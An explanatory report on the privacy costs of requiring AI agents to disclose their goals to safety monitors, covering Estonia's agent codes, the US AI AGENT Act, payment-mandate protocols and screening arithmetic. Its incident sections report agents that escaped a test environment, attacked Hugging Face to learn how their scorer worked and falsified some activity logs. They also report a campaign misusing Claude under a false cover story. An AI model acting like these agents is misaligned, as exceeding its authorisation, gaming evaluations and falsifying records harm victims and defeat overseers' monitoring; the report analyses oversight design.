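# Privacy costs of requiring AI agents to disclose their goals for safety monitoring

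## What a goal registry is and which schemes come closest to one

A goal registry is a searchable record of what people have set their AI agents to do, which an outside monitor can check for danger. An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools and accounts to carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. A personal agent does this for one user. Liina Vahtras, Estonia's minister of economy and industry, says people already have agents analyse their email, review their bank balances and phone plans, and search for cheaper flights, according to Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia's AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026). An agent that also buys the ticket may hold the user's credit card details.

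An agent can take a string of consequential actions before any person notices, so a registry that told monitors beforehand what agents were trying to do might help them catch a harmful plan early. But a personal agent pursues its user's goals, so the registry would also reveal the user's plans. A record of an agent looking for a divorce lawyer, for example, shows that its user is thinking about divorce.

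An entry in the registry is a declared goal, which is someone's written statement of what the agent is for, and the agent may later do something else.

### Three meanings of "goal"

Suppose a user gives an agent the instruction "Get me to Oslo by Friday noon for under 200 euros." To carry it out, the agent forms subgoals, such as checking the calendar for clashes, opening several travel sites, finding the card details and working out whether a night train would be better than flying. The model behind the agent also has tendencies it acquired in training. It may favour whichever fare a site lists first, or services that its developer owns. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) raises that last possibility and compares it with the way large platforms favour their own products.

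A registry can easily record the instruction, because it already exists as text and the company that runs the agent already receives it. The instruction's weakness is that it is short. Chan and colleagues give the example of an agent whose goal is to continually find and hire the people who will contribute most to a company over the long term. To pursue that goal, the agent might screen résumés, hold interviews, make the final decision and then study how the recruits perform. A registry entry containing that one-line instruction would be accurate but would leave out nearly everything the agent did.

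Only continuous logging captures subgoals. AutoGPT, an early program for turning a language model into an agent, took a high-level goal from the user and then repeatedly produced reasoning, a plan, a criticism of the plan and an action. Each repetition could introduce a new subgoal. Definitions of "agent" differ on whether goals can change in this way. *AI AGENT Act*, a summary by the Office of Senator Mark Warner, describes an agent as making decisions "in service of a defined goal", which suggests a fixed goal. Under the definition that Tech Policy Press quotes in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation*, agents "set and update goals" themselves. AutoGPT fits the second definition better, and for an agent of that kind, a goal filed at the start starts to go out of date at the first step. Agents can also delegate parts of a task to other agents, each with its own instruction.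 In 2024 Chan and colleagues wrote that researchers lacked methods for detecting when an agent had done this.

An agent's tendencies hardly fit into a registry. The user did not choose them and usually cannot describe them, and the developer may not know them either. The developer can supply indirect evidence about the model, such as past incidents and the results of tests for dangerous capabilities. Because that evidence is the same for everyone who uses the model, it would reveal almost nothing about any one user. The user's instruction is the easiest to collect, but it reveals the user's plan in the user's own words. In practice, a declared goal will nearly always be the instruction or a summary of it.

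### Identifiers, monitoring and logs

Chan and colleagues compare three kinds of measure for gaining "visibility" into AI agents, meaning information about who uses them, where, how and why. They do not propose a goal registry, and they call for more study of all three kinds of measure before anyone puts them into force. Much of the work would fall to the provider (their word is "deployer"), the company that runs an agent and serves it to users, because it can see all of the agent's inputs and outputs.

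An agent identifier is a code that marks an action as an agent's and can link it to a user or provider. It might be a watermark on an image or a line in the header of a request to another company's computers. Its designer has to decide which actions carry the code, who can read it, and whether it points to a particular agent or only shows that some agent took part. The bank, the payee or both might be able to read the code on a payment. The provider attaches the code and can add an "agent card" with further details. In an example from Chan and colleagues, members of the public report an agent that is running a financial scam. The regulator takes the identifier from the transactions, matches it to a card, and asks the provider to investigate the agent or shut it down.

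Real-time monitoring means checking an agent's actions as they happen, with the power to stop them. The provider can do it, and so can a bank or travel site that the agent is dealing with. It doesn't have to leave a record. When the paper came out, some cloud companies already offered certain customers language models without stored logs, on condition that live monitoring for abuse stayed on. Real-time monitoring can therefore be the least intrusive of these measures, but the monitor must decide immediately, so it suits clear rules, such as a spending cap or a ban on a particular tool. It can also combine signals from many agents. For example, prices that move together may point to collusion that can't be detected from any single agent's behavior.

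Activity logs are records of an agent's inputs and outputs, and they can also cover its reasoning, memory and tool use. The provider can log all of this, while a travel site can log only its own dealings with the agent. Logs can range from occasional summaries to complete records. Because some harms surface late, Chan and colleagues expect that certain logs will have to be kept long after the agent is gone. Full logs would include both the agent's instruction and its subgoals. A provider that keeps such logs and lets a safety team search them therefore already has something close to a goal registry, although it isn't called one and no outsider inspects it.

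The paper warns that if agents take over a wide range of human activities, information about agents will be more or less information about the people behind them. It may also be easier to gather than information about people has been, because it all passes through the provider. The paper also warns that governments or providers could abuse this access to watch people's personal lives without good reason. Agent cards may identify users, and logs may count as personal data under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, for instance when an agent has had access to files that contain people's details.

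Chan and colleagues worry about concentrated power mainly in cases where people run agents themselves, on their own or rented machines, without a provider. To reach those agents, companies that rent out computing power could look for large deployments, or banks and websites could turn away agents without an approved identifier. Both methods rely on firms that are already large. So few companies dominate the rental of computing power that, by the paper's estimate, monitoring their customers would be equivalent to monitoring much of society. If the useful websites admit only agents from certified providers, users will have to accept those providers' terms, including any logging. Chan's summary of *Visibility into AI Agents* suggests collecting less at first. In some cases it may be enough to know that an agent used a certain tool, without knowing what passed between them.

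### Estonia's agent code

Estonia has come closest to a public register of personal agents. In June 2026 Prime Minister Kristen Michal backed a plan for "AI ID codes", under which an agent could act for a person, a company or an organisation within set limits. For example, an agent might be allowed only to view data, to prepare a document, or to act up to a certain sum of money, according to the Estonian government's *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* (2026). The plan was meant to spare people from giving an assistant all their rights, services and data at once.

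Limits of this kind are close to goals but don't specify the agent's purpose. For example, a reader who sees that an agent has permission to draw up payments of up to 500 euros knows what it can do, but not whether the money is for a school trip or a lawyer.

The draft law that followed in the autumn was more modest. According to Daily Baltic, which drew on the public broadcaster ERR, it would let a person register an additional code for an agent. A shared register would link the code to the person, so the authorities could check on whose behalf an agent was acting. The initial plan would have let both companies and individuals register agents, with more than one agent per person. Now only individuals will be able to register at first, with one agent each, and the government will assess how that works before considering going further.

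This narrowing keeps the register small, but it may not help the people in it. Someone with several codes could use one for the agent that handles medical errands and another for the agent that shops. With a single code, anyone who obtains the logs of two services can link that person's records, unless the code changes from one service to the next, as a pseudonymous identifier would.

Other bodies had 12 days to respond to the draft, and practitioners, state institutions and lawyers all criticised it, according to *Министр экономики хочет ускорить принятие закона об ИИ-агентах, критики призывают к осторожности* (2026) in the Russian-language business paper Деловые ведомости. Cybernetica, an IT company that helped to design Estonia's e-government, sent an 11-page response that called the draft incomplete, contradictory and badly prepared, said it could be dangerous if adopted as it stood,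 and advised the ministries not to approve it. No ministry had approved it by the deadline, and the only government body that had was the State Chancellery.

Cybernetica's objection, at least as its development manager Arne Ansper put it to ERR, concerns security more than privacy. Registering an agent does not make it secure. The agent would also need a way to prove what it is and to sign, about as strong as an Estonian ID card. Ansper warned that if protection were weaker and users gave the agent broad authority, the overall level of security could fall. Vahtras replied that the codes would not give agents identities of their own and would only help people to distinguish themselves from machines acting in their name. That is a step back from the "digital identities for AI agents" of the June announcement, and it does not answer Ansper's point about authentication.

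Teige reported in *Estonia's Code for AI* (2026) that the cabinet approved the bill, an amendment to the Public Information Act, on 12 November 2026. Its stated aim is to make clear whether a person or an agent performed an action, and to keep agents' actions safe, controllable and tied to a specific person, according to Деловые ведомости's *Правительство одобрило создание кода для ИИ-агентов, вызвавшее критику* (2026). An official who looks up a code will learn whose agent it is, but the scheme, as the government and the press have described it, does not cover what the user wants from the agent.

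### The AI AGENT Act

US Senator Mark Warner of Virginia released a discussion draft of the AI AGENT ("Access, Gatekeeper Exchange, and Nondiscriminatory Transfer") Act on 29 June 2026 and introduced the bill on 21 July as S. 5051. It went to the Senate Commerce Committee, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The bill is mainly a competition measure. The draft would require online platforms with more than 50 million American customers or subscribers to let users send an agent in their place, on the same terms as the users themselves. In return, the agents' providers would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, before their agents could use the platforms' interfaces.

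Warner's summary describes an FTC "registry of trusted, secure AI agents", but under the discussion draft itself, the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), providers register rather than agents. The Commission may let providers register by vouching for themselves, and it or an approved certification body then has 180 days to evaluate the registration. A provider that violates its duties can lose its place in the registry. The draft comes closest to registering users in its definition of "provider", which includes a user who runs an agent purely for personal use. A hobbyist with a home-built shopping agent, for example, would personally have to register with the FTC.

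The draft does require an agent to keep real-time records of its actions, show them to the user on request, and delete them if the user directs it to. The agent may not sell the user's data or use it for advertising or profiling. These records go from the agent to the user, whereas a goal registry would send information from the user to a monitor.

The user's instruction still has some legal weight under the draft, which bars an agent from managing a user's affairs in a way that is inconsistent with "the directions or reasonable expectations of the user". Any dispute over that clause would depend on what the user had asked for, so the instruction would probably be disclosed as evidence, though nobody would have to file it beforehand.

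When Senator Warner introduced the bill, he cited an incident from the same month. Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, had announced on 16 July that a swarm of agents had hacked into part of its systems. OpenAI then reported that the agents were its own and had escaped from a test environment that was supposed to be isolated. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, later investigated and estimated that about 700 agents carried out the attack. Davis Wright Tremaine's lawyers think the incident shows the importance of the bill's rules on cybersecurity, auditable records and registration. But it is hard to see what registration would have done here, because the agents were models under test, no consumer had authorised them, and they did not come in through an interface that checks for registered providers.

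The bill might also fail to cover ordinary consumer agents. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that it does not address agents that take control of a user's browser and interact with a platform as if they were the user. Chan and colleagues had noted the same weakness in 2024, writing that an agent can avoid the access point built for agents by imitating a person.

### The missing field

Estonia's bill registers a person and the AI AGENT Act registers a provider. Neither registers a goal, and a goal registry is for now best treated as a proposal. The closest match in these schemes and papers is one line in an appendix to *Visibility into AI Agents*, in a list of what an agent card might contain. The line covers the goal that the user set and also the one that the agent seems to be working towards in practice. A reader with both could see where they differ. The user or provider could enter the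 specified goal on a form, but working out what the system appears to be achieving would take monitoring or logs.

A card belongs to an identifier, and those who deal with the agent may be able to see it. Chan and colleagues thought that the card should contain more information when the activity is riskier. A goal registry would go further by gathering such entries in one place and making them searchable. Estonia is already planning a shared register that links codes to people, and adding goals to it would technically require only one more field.

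The loss of privacy would depend largely on who could search the registry and how much they could see. Chan and colleagues distinguish how detailed the records are from how many of them a reader can open. The records might be totals, individual entries without names, or entries with names. A reader might be able to browse all of them, run only approved searches, or open a single record at a time after giving a compelling reason. A registry of named entries that officials can browse freely and one that provides only totals would both fit the definition, but they would affect privacy very differently.

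Chan and colleagues also discuss where to begin, pointing to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the US regulator of futures markets, which collects identifying information on traders above a certain size. For agents, they suggest that tools with high-risk uses, such as scientific platforms that handle pathogens, may deserve priority, and that visibility into business uses may matter more than into personal ones. A registry of personal agents' goals would start with the uses they suggest may matter less.

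## What a declared goal tells a safety monitor

If a goal registry is going to expose people's plans, it should give the monitor information that other records don't. Most researchers who argue for disclosure mean identifiers, logs or a register of agents, so their arguments need some adapting to apply to goals.

### The case for disclosure

When an agent causes harm, someone has to work out whose agent it was. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical user in 2030 who lets an assistant speed up a slow home internet connection. Three months later, the FBI comes to the user's door because one agent in a chain from several companies routed the traffic through a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the one that approved the route. The investigators lack a link between each action an AI takes and some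 human. The paper calls this link "thin identity" and compares it to the rules that require banks to verify their customers' identities.

An agent identifier could supply that tie without a declared goal. Singapore's Cyber Security Agency already advises organisations to keep a registry of trusted agents and check their credentials, according to *AI Identity* (2026). A declared goal adds evidence about fault. A record that the user in the story asked for a faster connection would help show that they never asked for a break-in.

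A registry might also reveal a danger spread over many agents. Chan and colleagues point out that one agent quickly moving investments between institutions may be harmless, while vast numbers doing it at once could crash a stock market. Similarly, if thousands of users told their agents to move their savings out of the same bank on Friday, a regulator with access to the registry could detect the bank run before the first transfer. This is probably the best argument for collecting goals in advance, and the regulator would need only a count of similar entries, without the names.

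A monitor could also check an agent's conduct against its declared goal. An agent looking for a cheap flight has no obvious reason to open its user's tax records. Most cases are harder to judge. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The instruction doesn't specify which platform to use, which customers to approach or how to market to them, so the agent has to use discretion. Human agents have the same problem, and the common law requires them to interpret their instructions reasonably and sometimes to ask for clarification. A monitor would have to judge what was reasonable for every agent it checked.

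The monitor would also need a record of what the agent did. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) criticises the European Union's registry requirement for AI systems because nothing in it binds a system's behaviour in operation to its registry entry.

Finally, disclosure could give the public an early warning. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) urges government agencies to study agents with their developers while the technology is young, to identify risks and show companies and individuals how to adapt. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues documented 30 prominent agents and found no public information for 135 of 240 safety-related fields. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, the evaluation organisation METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically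 and investigate the most serious ones in depth. But these gaps concern products and their failures, and developers could fill most of them without disclosing any user's goal.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is a useful test because investigators could read both the agents' instructions and their reasoning. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts. OpenAI set the investigation's scope and could redact non-public information from the report.

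OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit a known flaw in a piece of software. Each agent had instructions to use only the flaw specified for its task. A truthful registry entry would have read something like "exploit this program through this flaw, as a test". A monitor searching for alarming goals would have flagged all of these agents, because each had orders to hack something. The entries would not have identified the roughly 1,200 agents that began exchanging messages without permission, or the 700 of those that went on to attack Hugging Face.

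Many of the agents that misbehaved had impossible tasks. In its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI says that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another came from that group. Nobody had set impossible tasks on purpose, so nobody would have declared them. The agents formed the goal of attacking Hugging Face while they were working, mostly because they hoped to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Of 100 agents that joined during the peak hour, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, although an AI system classified them and Wijk and colleagues had no time to check its work carefully.

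The instruction would have been much more useful as a standard for checking the agent's actions. One agent wrote in its reasoning, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Anyone comparing its task with its traffic could have seen the same thing. But OpenAI already had both, so it didn't need a registry to compare them. The company has since tested a second model that reviews risky actions before an agent takes them. In preliminary experiments, this model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record tested.

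The alarms came from records of activity. On 27 June a security tool picked up agents scanning OpenAI's internal research network. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. Knowing the agents' assigned task didn't help the staff and may have reassured them, since scanning a network can look like part of a hacking test. On 5 July an alert about an outage led responders to discover that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal service. OpenAI took the service offline and made some fixes, and the tests resumed on 7 July. The alert that led OpenAI to connect its agents with the attack came on 19 July, about a week after the break-in, and concerned unusual requests involving account identities.

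By then the victim, Hugging Face, had found the intrusion without OpenAI's help. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how its detection system correlated signals from across its security data, and how its staff reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events. The staff didn't know which model was behind the attack or what anyone had asked the model to do.

OpenAI judges, with hindsight, that its current system for monitoring agents' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Reasoning is far more intrusive to collect than a one-line goal, because a personal agent may reason about anything it has read in its user's email. Activity records are not always accurate. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified some entries in about 7% of the transcripts, though the cases they noticed were small and obvious experiments.

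Disclosure might have helped most with attribution. OpenAI did not link the agents to Hugging Face's announcement until 20 July, four days after it came out, when OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. An identifier attached to the agents' requests could have saved several days, but it might have been lost along the way because the agents sent some of their traffic through a third party's compromised system.

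### An espionage campaign with a cover story

In the Hugging Face case, the instructions were accurate and the agents departed from them. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes people who lied about their purpose. In mid-September 2025, the company detected what it believes is a Chinese state-sponsored group using its Claude models to break into other organisations' systems. The group targeted about 30 organisations and succeeded in a handful of cases. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work.

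The operators presented all this as defensive security testing. They would presumably have told a registry the same thing, and their entry would have looked like those of honest security firms. A more detailed entry might not have helped either, because each task looked legitimate on its own.

Anthropic says that the activity eventually triggered detection because it was sustained. The pace and volume of requests then showed how much the AI was doing alone, since at its peak it carried out several operations per second. None of this evidence depended on what the operators said they were doing.

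A registry could have asked for something easier to check than a purpose. For example, it could have asked for the name of the client whose systems the agents were testing, and a monitor could have called that client. The operators might have invented or bribed a client, but the agents' traffic would still have gone to organisations that weren't on the form. But honest security firms would also have to name their clients, many of whom would prefer to keep the testing secret.

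Two incidents can't show how useful declared goals would be. Both were hacking cases, not misuse of an ordinary person's assistant, and both were discovered through activity records when no goal registry existed that could have caught them. A registry would catch people who type a harmful aim in plain words, as some surely would, but the provider already receives those words and can screen them without passing them on.

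### One correct alert in 1,100

When dangerous agents are rare, most of the agents a screen flags can be harmless. Suppose a registry covers 100 million agents, of which 100 are dangerous, and a screen catches 90% of the dangerous ones while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the rest. These figures are invented, but the error rates are optimistic for software that must judge a person's intentions from a line or two of text.

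- True alerts: 0.9 × 100 = 90
- False alerts: 0.001 × 99,999,900 ≈ 100,000
- Share of alerts that are correct: 90 ÷ 100,090 ≈ 0.09%, or about one in 1,100

An alert from the screen makes the chance that an agent is dangerous about 900 times higher than the starting one in a million, but the chance is still below a tenth of one percent. For half of the alerts to be correct, the screen could wrongly flag only about one in every 1.1 million harmless agents.

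Someone has to look into each alert. OpenAI now expects its teams to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false. At half an hour each, 100,000 false alerts would take 50,000 hours, about a year's work for 28 people. They would spend nearly all that time reading the plans of users who had done nothing wrong. True alerts could also be hard to recognise. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of the METR investigation worries that one employee may have to handle alerts from hundreds or thousands of agents, and that harmful coordination between the agents won't be obvious from any single transcript.

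The result changes greatly if the monitor screens only agents that can use high-risk tools, such as laboratory platforms or software for probing networks. Suppose 80 of the 100 dangerous agents have such tools, and the screen still catches 90% of those 80.

| Agents screened | Harmless agents wrongly flagged | True alerts | False alerts | Correct alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 million | 0.1% | 90 | about 100,000 | 1 in 1,100 |
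| 1 million with high-risk tools | 0.1% | 72 | about 1,000 | 1 in 15 |
| 100,000 with high-risk tools | 0.1% | 72 | about 100 | 2 in 5 |
| 100,000 with high-risk tools | 1% | 72 | about 1,000 | 1 in 15 |

With 100,000 agents in the screen, two alerts in five are correct, and the monitor doesn't have to read the goals of the other 99.9 million. But it misses 28 dangerous agents instead of 10, because 20 of them use only ordinary tools. The bottom row may be more realistic for a group this small. Security testers and biologists have legitimate goals that resemble dangerous ones, so a screen would probably make more mistakes about them than about people booking flights.

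The improvement comes from knowing which tools an agent can use. The provider already has that information, and it usually reveals less about the user's plans than the goal does.

### What a false declaration is worth

Supporters of a registry can argue that even a lie is useful, because the liar has to put it on record. A legislature could penalise false entries, and proving that someone knowingly filed a false statement may be easier than proving what they intended to do with an agent. Someone would also have to be liable for the penalty. Arbel and colleagues would provide for this by having AIs act through a new kind of company, which identifiable humans must own and whose every action must carry a digital certificate. A registry could also reward honesty. *Law at the Speed of AI* describes a scheme by Werbach in which the people responsible for an agent would register its function, data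 permissions and degree of autonomy, and would receive legal protections in return. They could lose those protections if they misstated the function.

Penalties only deter people a court can reach, so they would have done little to stop a state-sponsored group working from abroad. They might work better on a domestic company that registers an agent for comparing prices and then uses it for price-fixing. There would have been no false statement to punish in the Hugging Face case.

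A false declaration can also conflict with what the agent then does, and a monitor can detect that conflict. Honest users' agents would add to the false alerts whenever they took a reasonable but unexpected route. Checking for conflicts is more informative when the declaration is specific. Almost any kind of hacking is compatible with "security testing", but much of it would conflict with "testing this company's servers this week". Similarly, hardly anything a personal agent did could contradict "personal errands". "Book a divorce lawyer before Friday" would be much easier to check, but it would reveal the divorce to the monitor.

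## What each field of a registry entry says about the user

Several technical standards already specify what an agent must reveal about its task before another company will deal with it. The fields in these standards show what a realistic registry entry might contain, and the designers have also had to decide who should see which part.

### What agents already have to reveal

Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets agents from different companies work together. It reached version 1.0 in March 2026, according to specification.website. Each agent publishes an "agent card", a file at a standard web address that other agents can fetch. The site's *A2A agent cards* lists the card's contents as the agent's name, description, version and skills, and sometimes the provider. An agent can also keep a fuller card for authenticated readers, according to the field definitions in Google Cloud's *Package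 lf.a2a.v1*.

The A2A card has no field for the user's goal, unlike the card that Chan and colleagues imagined. It describes a service, such as the "Recipe Agent" in Google Cloud's example, and all the service's users share the same card, so it reveals almost nothing about any one user.

Payment protocols come much closer to recording goals, because shops and banks want proof that the user asked for the purchase. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), now at version 0.2, has the user approve signed statements called mandates. If the user won't be there to confirm the purchase, the mandate starts out "open", meaning it contains conditions but no specific basket of items. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of an instruction to buy a pair of shoes when the price falls below $100. Once the agent finds a match, it signs a "closed" mandate for that one purchase, and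 the merchant checks the purchase against the user's conditions.

AP2 divides the conditions between two mandates. The Checkout Mandate goes to the merchant and covers permitted shops, acceptable items and quantities. The Payment Mandate can cover the price range, total budget, frequency, cards and payment dates. It goes to the card network, the merchant's payment processor and the "credential provider", which may be the user's digital wallet. The merchant therefore doesn't normally learn how much more the user would have paid. But under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, one company may play several of these roles, so a merchant that processes its own payments could see the user's upper limit too.

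Each mandate can also hide some of its contents from the company that receives it. Each shop and item is replaced by a code computed from its text, and the agent reveals only the text that the recipient needs. A user who would accept any of three shops can buy from one without telling it about the other two. AP2 requires this because unused conditions could "leak unnecessary user intent". The software that collects the user's approval may add decoy codes so that the recipient can't count the alternatives.

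In Mastercard's draft standard, *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026), the base credential contains the user's email address and the last four digits of their card number. The network receives the final payment details, and the merchant receives the final basket.

Cybersource, a payment company that Visa owns, asks for something closer to a registry entry. When a customer tells a shopping agent what they want, the agent sends Cybersource a "purchase intent". Cybersource's *Intelligent Commerce Developer Guide* (2025) requires a description, a spending limit, an expiry time, the customer's IP address and details of their device. The agent may add a preferred merchant and the customer's original prompt. Visa's *Initiate a Purchase Intent* lists the same fields and marks the feature as a pilot.

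Visa also runs an Agent Registry Service, where providers must register so that Visa can check their agents' signatures. The registry covers agents, while the instructions that consumers approve travel separately in an encrypted package of up to 512,000 bytes, enough for tens of thousands of words. Both the registry and the package are only for purchases.

Merchants get less information about the user. Under Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol* (2025), the merchant learns from a signed message whether a recognised agent is there to browse or to pay. If the user consents, the agent can also share an email address, a phone number, a loyalty number or a reference to the user's card account.

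| Scheme | Fields closest to a goal | Who receives them | How long they stay valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2A agent card | The agent's description and skills | Anyone who fetches the card | As long as the service publishes it |
| AP2 Checkout Mandate | Shops, items, quantities | Merchant | Until any expiry time (one hour in AP2's examples) |
| AP2 Payment Mandate | Payees, spending limits, dates, cards | Credential provider, card network, payment processor | Until any expiry time (one hour in AP2's examples) |
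| Verifiable Intent | Shops, items, price range | Merchant for the basket, network for the payment | 24 hours to 30 days when the agent acts alone |
| Cybersource purchase intent | Description, spending limit, sometimes the prompt | The business running the agent, and Cybersource | Until the expiry time |
| Trusted Agent Protocol | Whether the agent is browsing or paying | Merchant | One use per signature |

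The last column shows when a permission expires. An expired mandate can't authorise a purchase, but the companies that received it may still have copies. AP2's specification doesn't cover how long mandates are kept, though the parties are supposed to produce them if there is a dispute. Nishant Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, the standards body taking over AP2's development, describes the mandates as "a durable record of consent".

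AP2 also leaves open whether these companies may share mandates with others. A goal registry could rely on such sharing instead of asking users to fill in a form. The two mandates for a purchase carry a matching code, so anyone who received both could link the shopping list to the budget.

### One user's entries

Suppose Clara lives in Utrecht and works in payroll at a freight company called Veldt. She and her husband, Peter, have been planning fertility treatment, but she now wants a divorce. Three agents are helping her, and she has to register each under her own name. These entries are invented, but most of the fields have counterparts in the payment schemes.

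| Field | Lawyer | Clinics | Jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal text | Find a divorce lawyer I can see before Peter gets back | Compare prices for egg freezing | Apply for payroll jobs in Groningen without Veldt finding out |
| Spending limit | 300 euros | 6,000 euros | None needed |
| Deadline | 14 May | 30 September | 1 August |
| Permitted accounts | New email, new bank account | New email, new bank account, patient portal | New email, CV folder, calendar |
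| Counterparties | Family lawyers in Utrecht | Three fertility clinics | Any employer except Veldt |
| Times of revision | Created 2 May, 23:40 | Created 10 January; changed 3 May, 00:15 | Created 3 May, 00:50 |

The registry keeps old versions of each entry. Until 3 May the clinic entry read "Compare IVF clinics with experience of low sperm count", and the agent could use the couple's joint savings.

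The goal text reveals the most about the user, and a reader doesn't have to infer any of it. It also contains Clara's requests for secrecy. She needs to tell her agents who mustn't find out, but this also tells anyone reading the entry who would most like to know. A short summary such as "find a family lawyer" would leave Peter out. Cybersource's form can hold either kind of text, since it requires a description and makes the customer's own prompt optional. One of the guide's sample prompts asks for men's black running shoes in size 10.5 for up to $150, which already reveals the buyer's shoe size, budget and probable sex.

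By itself, a limit of 6,000 euros could be for a holiday or a used car. A clinic that saw it would know the most Clara was willing to pay, and would have less reason to offer her 4,500. The 300 euros for the lawyer suggest that she is paying for a first consultation and hasn't committed to a court case.

Anyone who reads a deadline of 14 May alongside the goal text can tell roughly when Peter is due home and that Clara may be alone until then, which the date alone would not reveal. The Cybersource guide includes a sample prompt for a morning flight from Austin to Chicago on 14 September, which similarly reveals when a customer will be out of town. Good security can make deadlines more revealing. AP2 recommends that an open mandate expire as soon as the task allows, which limits what a misbehaving agent can do with it but also brings the expiry time closer to the user's real deadline.

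The list of permitted accounts shows that Clara is a patient somewhere and that she has opened a bank account. The list includes the same email address in all three entries, so a reader could connect them even if the registry removed her name. Payment schemes have similar links. For example, AP2 gives each card an identifier, and the same card may appear in a user's mandates for very different purchases.

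Counterparties can reveal a goal that the registry has hidden. If an agent is contacting three fertility clinics, a reader can guess why without seeing the goal text. In the jobs entry, the reader can learn from the exception where Clara works. AP2's rule for merchants avoids this problem by listing only the merchants the user permits, but a job search has too many possible employers for such a list.

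The revision times show that Clara created two entries and changed a third within 70 minutes, around midnight. Even a reader who couldn't see the text would suspect that something had happened to her that night. Comparing the clinic entry with its old version shows that she had stopped planning treatment with Peter and moved the spending out of their joint savings.

Revisions also record plans that the user abandoned. Suppose Clara and Peter made up a week later and she cancelled all three tasks. Her bank statement would show no payment to a lawyer or a clinic, but a registry that kept cancelled entries would still show that she had looked for both. Cybersource has separate requests for updating and cancelling a purchase intent, so a company that receives them can learn that a customer has changed their mind before any payment is made.

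Together, the entries describe a woman who is leaving her husband, job and city, and who wants to keep the option of having children. Peter's lawyer could use that in a dispute over money, and Veldt might pass her over for promotion. Readers would also draw some wrong conclusions. They might decide that Clara was leaving because of Peter's sperm count, though the entries don't give her reason. A language model could make the same mistake even if no person opened the record.

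### How the design changes the exposure

Fixed categories would remove much of this detail. The category "Legal services: family law" leaves out Peter and his return date, although it still hints at a divorce. The broader category "Professional services" could just as well refer to a tax adviser.

The monitor loses the same detail. Suppose a man's agent is hiring a private detective to find out where his wife has moved. He could truthfully file that under "professional services" too, and his entry would look just like Clara's. With the free text, the monitor could have told the two apart. A registry could use narrow categories where the danger is greatest, such as orders for laboratory supplies, and broad ones elsewhere, but a threat to one person may then fall into the same broad category as ordinary errands.

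Categories also protect people less when a reader can link their entries. Suppose a million users each register three agents in three different categories, and the users are spread evenly over the possible combinations. With 20 categories there are 20 × 19 × 18 ÷ 6 = 1,140 combinations, so about 877 users share each one. With 200 categories there are 1,313,400 combinations, which is more than the number of users. If the registry has only 20 categories but also shows the day of each user's first entry, and those days are spread evenly over a year, each group of 877 shrinks to between two and three people on average. Real users would cluster, so people with common combinations would be harder to identify than in this example, and people with unusual ones easier.

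Registering one goal for each agent would produce fewer entries. If a single assistant handled all of Clara's affairs, its entry might read "personal assistant", which is too vague to expose her or to help the monitor. If the registry required more detail, her divorce, treatment and job search would all appear in the same entry. Estonia plans to start with one agent per person, so adding goals to its register would create the same problem.

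Registering every task separately would let the monitor check each action against a specific purpose, as a merchant does with an AP2 mandate. Clara's clinic agent might then file one entry to request prices, another to ask about storage fees and a third to book a scan. Each would add a date and a detail about her treatment. The registry could delete each entry once the task was finished, whereas an entry for a permanent assistant might stay for years. Registration by task would therefore need a firm rule on deletion, because the entries would otherwise build up into a dated record of the user's activities.

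Replacing Clara's name with a code would stop a curious official from searching for her, but Peter would still recognise himself in the goal text because he knows when he is coming home. Using a different code for each entry would keep the lawyer entry separate from the clinic entries, unless their shared email address or bank account linked them. Technical fields can also link entries. Cybersource requires an IP address and a device fingerprint session with each purchase intent, and a registry that copied them would lose much of the benefit of its codes. But codes that can't be linked would weaken the monitor, because someone who divided a dangerous purchase among five agents would look like five people making harmless purchases.

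Public access suits the A2A card because the card describes a service. If a registry of goals were public, Veldt could search for its own name and find the entry containing the user's instruction not to let Veldt find out. Publishing only broad categories, without names or exact dates, would be much safer and might let outside researchers notice a sudden rise in one kind of goal.

Letting only a safety agency read the registry would keep out Veldt and the clinics. But the agency would still hold in one place the data that AP2 spreads across several companies, so one dishonest employee or one break-in could expose all of it. Peter's lawyer might also ask a court to order disclosure. AP2's designers expect mandates to serve as evidence when a buyer and a merchant disagree, and a divorce court might use Clara's entries as evidence too.

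### People who never registered

Peter may not use an agent, but the registry contains his name, the state of his marriage, his approximate date of return and, in the old version of the clinic entry, his sperm count. Clara supplied all of it, and probably didn't think she was registering him.

The payment schemes require consent only from the user. AP2 requires a "trusted surface", a screen on which the user reads and approves a mandate, but has no equivalent step for other people the purchase concerns. This gap hardly matters for a pair of shoes, but a shopping record can still contain someone else's details, because Cybersource's forms have optional fields for the delivery recipient's name, email address and phone number.

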